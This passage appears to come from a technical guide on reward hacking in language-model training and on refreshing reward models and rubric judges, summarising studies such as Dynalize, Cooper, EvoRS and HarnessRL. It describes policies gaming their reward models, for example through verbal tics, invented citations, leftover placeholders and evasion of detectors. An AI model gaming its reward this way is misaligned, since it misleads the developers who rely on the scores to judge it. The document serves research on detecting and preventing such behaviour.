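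Baldo and colleagues provide the best case for penalties. In their system, Dynalize, a language model reads 32 of the policy's responses every five steps, along with their rewards, and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favor. It can add one new penalty each time. A second model checks every response, and the reward becomes

Reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties the response triggers)

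The system drops a penalty when the policy no longer triggers it. The researchers trained policies for 200 steps on clinical counseling and creative writing and kept an external benchmark for each task out of the reward.

| Training | Counseling benchmark: best, final | Writing benchmark: best, final |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69, 3.37 | 58.9, 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92, 3.80 | 62.1, 60.5 |

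Without penalties, about 60% of the counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Adding penalties did not slow the growth of the "Okay" habit until one of them explicitly targeted it.

These penalties probably worked because each was specific and the system kept writing new ones. A reply that begins with "Okay" is hard to disguise, whereas a policy can get around a general instruction to detect exploitation in many ways. By the end of training, the policy's replies also triggered fewer than half as many of the penalties as those of a policy trained without them. That figure alone would be weak evidence of better counseling, because the policy was trained to avoid those penalties, but the benchmarks are convincing because it wasn't trained on them.

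A reply to the forum post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held out, and that the held-out measures determine how well the developer can evaluate the result. For a reward model, it seems reasonable to penalize narrow habits that a script can recognize and to keep the broader detectors, the gold evaluator, and the human readers out of training.

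Using a detector as a penalty can also make the decision rule less reliable. With a 10% starting probability of exploitation, 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability falls to 1.2% when the detector raises no flag. If the policy learns to evade the detector and recall drops to 30%, the probability after no flag is 7.6%. The developer would not notice the difference without grading some of the unflagged responses.

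## Retraining the judge and checking the new one

A refresh should teach the judge about the responses the policy writes now without spoiling its judgment of everything else. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy, and some from earlier checkpoints, on prompts outside the held-out set.
2. Oversample responses that earn a high reward but have weak independent support, such as a low score from the gold evaluator or the monitoring reward models.
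3. Obtain labels from people, or from an evaluator that had no part in training the old judge.
4. Mix the new comparisons with the old ones, and set some of the new ones aside for testing.
5. Train the new judge. If the judge grades against a rubric, this may mean rewriting criteria or the grading prompt.
6. Score the same test responses with both judges, and reject the new one if it fails an acceptance check.
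7. Replace the judge and resume from the last good checkpoint.
8. Restart the monitors with new baselines.

Oversampling matters because exploits can be a small share of the policy's responses. Suppose 10% of current responses combine a high reward with weak support. A random sample of 2,000 would include about 200 of them, whereas 1,000 random responses plus 1,000 suspicious ones would include about 1,100. The random half is still needed to measure how often the judge is wrong overall and to include high-scoring responses that deserve their scores. Without those, the new judge could learn to mark down anything that looks like a high-scoring answer. Pairing each suspicious response with another answer to the same prompt of about the same length also helps the judge learn to recognize the exploit rather than respond to length.

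The labels can't come from the old judge, as the self-labeled refreshes in image generation showed. Ackermann and colleagues tested a related method for text, which samples pairs from the current policy and gives them synthetic labels. It did worse than ordinary training in three of four comparisons. But human labels are slow to collect. Lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took 1.9 minutes per comparison, and at that rate 2,000 comparisons would take about 63 hours.

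### Reweighting the old comparisons

Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, which Ackermann and colleagues propose, avoids new labels altogether. It retrains the reward model on the original comparisons but gives each one a weight:

w = [π_now(chosen) · π_now(rejected)] / [π_start(chosen) · π_start(rejected)]

π_now and π_start are the probabilities that the current and starting policies assign to a response. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, w = 1.5. With enough data, minimizing the weighted loss gives the same reward model as training on comparisons collected from the current policy.

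A 1-billion-parameter policy trained to summarize Reddit posts beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with two reweighted refreshes. The same large reward model supplied the labels and judged the summaries, so the test can't show whether the policy was exploiting that model. The gain was similar, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano was used for both.

Much of this gain probably came from moving the reference point of the KL penalty rather than from the reweighting. At each refresh, the method also changes that reference point from the starting policy to the current one. In single runs, ordinary PPO reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement.

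The weights were also nearly equal. Exact weights for whole responses vary so much that a few comparisons would dominate the loss, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. After that, even a comparison that the current policy is 10⁴⁰ times less likely to produce gets about 91% of full weight.

Reweighting also can't supply evidence that the old data lack. If only three of the original comparisons contain invented citations, the reward model won't learn much from giving those three a larger weight. Reweighting is easy to try when the reward model is stale and the old data contain at least some responses like the current ones. A developer who moves the KL reference should move it to the last good checkpoint, because a penalty centered on an exploiting policy would help preserve the exploit.

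### Updating the judge while the policy trains

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the judge at every step of training on mathematics problems. The judge is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution. At each step, a rule-based checker picks a correct solution from the 16 the policy wrote for a problem. A language model then alters that solution to end in a wrong answer, and the judge trains to score the original above the altered copy.

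In a preliminary test, 96% of the solutions the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions, mostly because it couldn't parse unusual formats. It is therefore a reliable source of positive examples, but as a grader it would fail many good solutions.

The starting policy averaged about 55% accuracy on five benchmarks. When the policy was trained against a fixed copy of the judge, its reward rose close to the maximum while its accuracy fell to about 29%. (The paper gives this average as 38.9%, but the five scores it reports average 29.2%.) With a judge that kept updating, the policy reached 58.0%.

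The fixed judge scored 89.4% on a standard test of answer checking, and the updating judge stayed near 89.7% throughout, so test accuracy gave almost no basis for choosing between them.

*Cooper* is weaker evidence for open-ended tasks because it depends on reference answers and a checker, which a task like essay writing lacks. Using the checker directly as the reward worked nearly as well, at 57.5%. The negative examples were altered copies of correct solutions, not the policy's own exploits, so it isn't clear why the updates protected the judge so well.

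For tasks without an answer key, the corresponding approach is to collect preferences continuously. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on simulated human choices and compared several schedules for collecting them. The offline version collected every choice on the starting policy's responses. A periodic version collected 25,600 choices at a time, then retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data so far. The online version updated both models after every 64 choices.

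The best version was online and also selected which responses to compare. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses. The reward model had 100 small output networks, and the system requested a choice between the two responses for which their predictions varied most. When a prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment, for example, the system would request a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" rather than between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which would provide almost no information. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this version matched the offline version's result with 200,000.

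The same selection rule could reduce the number of labels a refresh needs. It shouldn't be the only rule, because it will miss an exploit that all 100 networks overrate. One simulator both made the choices and judged the final policies, so the comparison shows that online labels are efficient, but not that they prevent exploitation. The often-quoted thousandfold saving is an extrapolation to a million choices.

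In online training, earlier methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Adding a small positive constant to the signal that reinforces each response prevented this. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an older checkpoint also helped, but the resulting policies were not as good.

### A refresh that removed the old exploits

The clearest example of failed retraining comes from Baldo and colleagues. Using their system, Dynalize, they had already found 20 undesirable behaviors in a counseling policy, including asking several questions at once and needlessly explaining how a technique works. They used the list to build about 15,000 new comparisons. In each, the preferred reply showed none of the behaviors and the rejected reply to the same conversation showed at least one. They added these to about 30,000 original comparisons and retrained the reward model.

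Retraining raised the reward model's accuracy on the test set only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.61%. As before, when a policy was trained against the new reward model, its reward kept rising while its score on the external counseling benchmark rose and then fell. Most of the habits that Dynalize found in this run were new, which suggests that retraining closed the known loopholes and the policy found others.

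The recipe may have contributed by requiring every preferred reply to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. This was meant to ensure quality, but it also carried over any error that wasn't on the list. If the old model scored flattery too highly and nobody had listed flattery as a habit, flattering replies could easily have become preferred examples. A refresh with independent labels might have done better, though we can't tell from this experiment how much.

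Dynalize penalizes new habits as they appear, without changing the reward model. It penalizes a habit only if the habit appears on at least two prompts and doesn't overlap with one already on the list. The search for new habits runs in the background, so training doesn't have to stop. Penalties also improved the final policy when combined with the retrained reward model, so a developer can reasonably use both.

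The approach works only after a habit is visible in the responses. Common habits persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed and the list of penalties kept growing, which makes every response more work to check.

### EvoRS: a review every five steps

Sometimes a judge's criteria are reasonable but its scoring method is not. On 20 writing samples that resembled reward hacking, with features such as made-up authority, the average score was 0.96 from a judge using a checklist, 0.71 from one giving graded scores, and 0.42 from one that deducted points for flaws. Adding another criterion to the checklist might have made little difference, but a separate deduction could have a large effect.

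EvoRS, which Li and colleagues built, can therefore change the criteria, the scoring method and the rule for combining scores. It begins with one graded rubric and reviews it every five training steps:

1. An agent based on GPT-5.4 reads recent responses, along with the scores from each part of the judge.
2. It looks for three kinds of failure. *Validity* fails when a response earns reward without the intended behavior, *coverage* fails when the judge misses something that now matters, and *informativeness* fails when the scores no longer separate responses to the same prompt.
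3. If the evidence supports a diagnosis, the agent drafts several small repairs. Otherwise it changes nothing.
4. The current judge and every candidate score the same recent responses. By default, these come from 12 prompts, three each with low scores, high scores, widely varying scores and no special selection.
5. The candidate that best repairs the failure takes over. If none has a supported advantage, the current judge stays.

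A candidate judge must run without errors on every response. None of six reliability measures, such as calibration and the risk of exploitation, may fall by 0.05 or more. Its scores must also have a standard deviation of at least 0.02 and a range of at least 0.05, so a candidate can't pass by giving every response the same low score.

In one writing run, the agent noticed that responses with leftover placeholders and word-count tags still earned high rewards. At step 15, it added a score for such flaws and multiplied the main reward by it, so the new score could only lower the total. The penalty triggered too rarely, so the agent recalibrated it at step 20. At step 50, the system rejected a stricter version based on the replay because it narrowed the spread of scores. It rejected another at step 60 because the penalty also applied to ordinary technical and plain-language answers.

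The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 120 steps on writing and on role-play. Three language models judged the results on an external benchmark for each task. The hack rate in this table is the share of final writing responses that contain at least one predefined shortcut, such as unsupported statistics.

| Version | Writing score | Role-play score | Writing hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
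| Starting policy | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% |
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% |
| EvoRS's final judge, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 | 5.4% |
| Only the criteria can change | 56.6 | 61.2 | 6.0% |
| No selection among candidates | 57.0 | 62.5 | 10.8% |
| No option to reject an update | 56.8 | 63.9 | 5.4% |
| No memory of earlier updates | 56.9 | 62.4 | 8.5% |

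The role-play result is strong. EvoRS beat the fixed rubrics in 145 of 194 matched conversations, and the four other training methods tested all left the policy slightly worse than it began. The writing result is much less convincing. EvoRS won 502 comparisons with the fixed rubrics and lost 463. One judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, scored the trained policy only 0.2 points above the starting policy, while the other two scored it about 3 points above. Differences of a few tenths of a point between the writing ablations could easily be noise.

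The fourth row of the table is the most useful for planning a refresh. A new run that started with EvoRS's final judge produced no role-play gain. A judge revised for a late policy may not suit an early one, so a developer shouldn't assume that a refreshed judge will be best for the next run. The run that reused the final judge also had a lower writing hack rate than full EvoRS, a reminder that suppressing known shortcuts and improving quality are different goals.

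Reviews added about 6% to the average step time. The replay mainly checks how the scores behave, with an optional language-model review of the evidence, and doesn't compare the scores with gold scores. A candidate could therefore pass by separating responses well, even if it ranks them in the wrong order. In a separate blind check, EvoRS's rewards agreed with independent rankings better than the other methods' rewards did at most checkpoints, but that check wasn't used to decide which updates to accept.

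### A second test: the score should fall

HarnessRL (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics during training and tests each revision. If a criterion rewards a superficial feature, correcting it should lower the scores of responses that have the feature. HarnessRL therefore regrades the same eight responses with the revised rubric and accepts the revision only if their average score falls by 3.1 to 28.0 points on a 100-point scale.

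The lower limit is based on grading noise. The researchers regraded groups of responses with unchanged rubrics, and 95% of the resulting changes were below 3.1 points. The upper limit is the typical difference between the best and worst scores in a group, because a larger fall in the average suggests that the correction is too blunt. If a group averages 80, a rewrite that lowers the average to 68 passes, but one that lowers it to 78 or 45 fails. Each rewritten criterion must also still distinguish between some of the responses.

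HarnessRL averaged 49.8 on five outside benchmarks, one for each training domain, compared with 43.9 for training with fixed rubrics. Removing the component that tests updates lowered the average to 45.9. That component also tests changes to prompt selection and to the hints given to the policy, so testing rubric changes accounts for only part of the difference. Human annotators judged that 82.5% of the accepted rubric changes addressed the problem they were meant to fix.

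The average doesn't show which responses lost points. A 12-point fall could come from the four good responses in a group instead of the four exploits. HarnessRL's final rubrics ranked 48.9% of response pairs the way a stronger judge did, up from 38.4% with fixed rubrics, counting ties in reward as failures. HarnessRL's test works best alongside one that checks how the judge ranks responses.

### Four checks before replacing the judge

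These studies suggest four checks for a retrained reward model or a revised rubric. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Check | Test set | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The known exploit scores lower | 200 answers, each with and without invented citations | Prefers the citations in 82% of pairs | Prefers them in 11% |
| Good responses keep their rank | 300 pairs of sound answers with gold labels | 74% correct | 75% correct |
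| Accuracy on the old test holds | 2,000 original comparisons | 78.0% correct | 77.4% correct |
| Gold agreement on current responses rises | 400 random pairs from the current policy | 58% correct | 71% correct |

The developer should decide in advance how much loss is acceptable on the old test. Suppose the limit is 2 points and the test has 2,000 comparisons. The new judge gets 90 wrong that the old one got right, and 78 right that the old one got wrong, for a net loss of 12 comparisons, or 0.6 points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.7, so the new judge just passes. With only 500 comparisons and the same rates, the interval would be twice as wide and the result would be unclear.

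On current responses, the new judge corrects 84 errors and makes 32 new ones. The net gain of 52 pairs, or 13 points, is almost five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

None of the test prompts should appear in the new judge's training data. Some of the gold labels should also come from a different source than the training labels. Otherwise the judge could pass by copying one evaluator's mistakes.

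A judge can pass all four checks and still be easy to exploit. Baldo and colleagues' retrained reward model would probably have passed the first and third. A better test is to optimize against the new judge before relying on it. The developer can have the new judge pick the best of 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts, then have the gold evaluator compare those picks with the old judge's. A short trial training run optimizes harder against the judge, but its results can be falsely reassuring, since the benchmark in Baldo and colleagues' experiment improved at first.

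### Linking the scores of two judges

After the replacement, the reward curve may jump even though the policy hasn't changed, because two versions of a reward model can have different zero points and spread their scores differently. Rubric scores have the same problem when the criteria change. In one HarnessRL example, the rubric for a task changed between steps 130 and 260. The average reward for the task fell from 100.0 to 32.8 over that period, while a stronger judge's rating of the responses rose from 58.1 to 61.0.

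A fixed set of responses can link the two scales. Both judges score the set, and the developer converts each new score like this:

Linked score = m_old + (s_old / s_new) · (new score − m_new)

Here m and s are each judge's mean and standard deviation on the fixed set. Suppose the developer switches judges at step 300:

| | Old judge | New judge | New judge, on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, mean | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
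| Fixed set, standard deviation | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Policy at step 300 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Policy at step 400 | – | 0.7 | 2.8 |

If the developer joined the raw scores, the reward would appear to fall from 3.2 to 0.4 at the switch. On the linked scale, the new judge scores the same responses at step 300 0.6 points lower than the old one did, which is the size of the correction. The reward then rises by 0.2 from step 300 to 400. The curve should still have a visible break at step 300, because the 0.6-point fall comes from the change of judge, not from a change in the policy.

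The fixed set should contain ordinary responses of varied quality and leave out known exploits, on which the judges are supposed to disagree. If a fifth of the set were exploits that the old judge overrated by one point, m_old and every linked score would rise by 0.2, which would hide a third of the correction. The two judges also need to rank the responses in the fixed set similarly. If they don't, they are measuring different things, and no change of scale will make their scores comparable.

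If a developer has stored the policy's answers from every checkpoint, it is simpler to rescore them all with the new judge and draw a new curve. With 300 prompts and 12 checkpoints, this takes 3,600 judge calls. Linking is more useful for comparisons with older runs whose answers are gone.

After the judge is retrained, any signal that uses its score needs a new baseline, including the reward spread and the gap between the judge's score and those of the monitoring reward models. Detectors that read a reward model's internal representation need retraining if that model has changed. Gold scores, phrase counts and response lengths don't depend on the judge, so their curves can continue unbroken. Since the run has just had a problem, it makes sense to restart each cumulative sum at half its limit.

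### Forgetting, and chasing a moving judge

Retraining may also make a judge forget what it learned from older comparisons. If a developer trains it only on recent comparisons, in which long answers usually lose, it may start to give higher scores to answers that are too short. Mixing in the old data helps prevent this, and repeating the old test helps detect it. None of these studies documents this kind of forgetting, and *Cooper*'s judge kept its test accuracy through continuous updates, so forgetting is not inevitable, but it is a risk worth testing for.

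Dynalize had a small version of this problem, because it drops penalties that the policy no longer triggers. In the creative writing run, it added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, later dropped it, and had to add it back at step 45. The acceptance tests should therefore keep examples of every known exploit permanently, even after the policy stops using it.

Frequent changes to the judge can also make the policy spend many steps learning and unlearning the same habit, for example if one update rewards detail and the next penalizes it. HarnessRL measured how often an accepted rubric change undid a recent one. By the end of training, the rate was 1.6% with the full system, 14.1% without the component that tests updates, and 22.3% without either that component or a memory of past changes.

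Ackermann and colleagues found that refreshing the reward model after every 100,000 training samples gave a higher gold score than refreshing after every 25,000 or 50,000. They suspect the cause is PPO's value function, a separate network that predicts the reward and has to start over with each new reward model. GRPO has no such network, so its best interval may be shorter. *Cooper* could update at every step, probably because the correct answers never changed and each update pushed the judge toward the same target. For open-ended tasks, a developer can keep the judge fixed between refreshes and record the reason for every change, so that nobody reverses one without new evidence.
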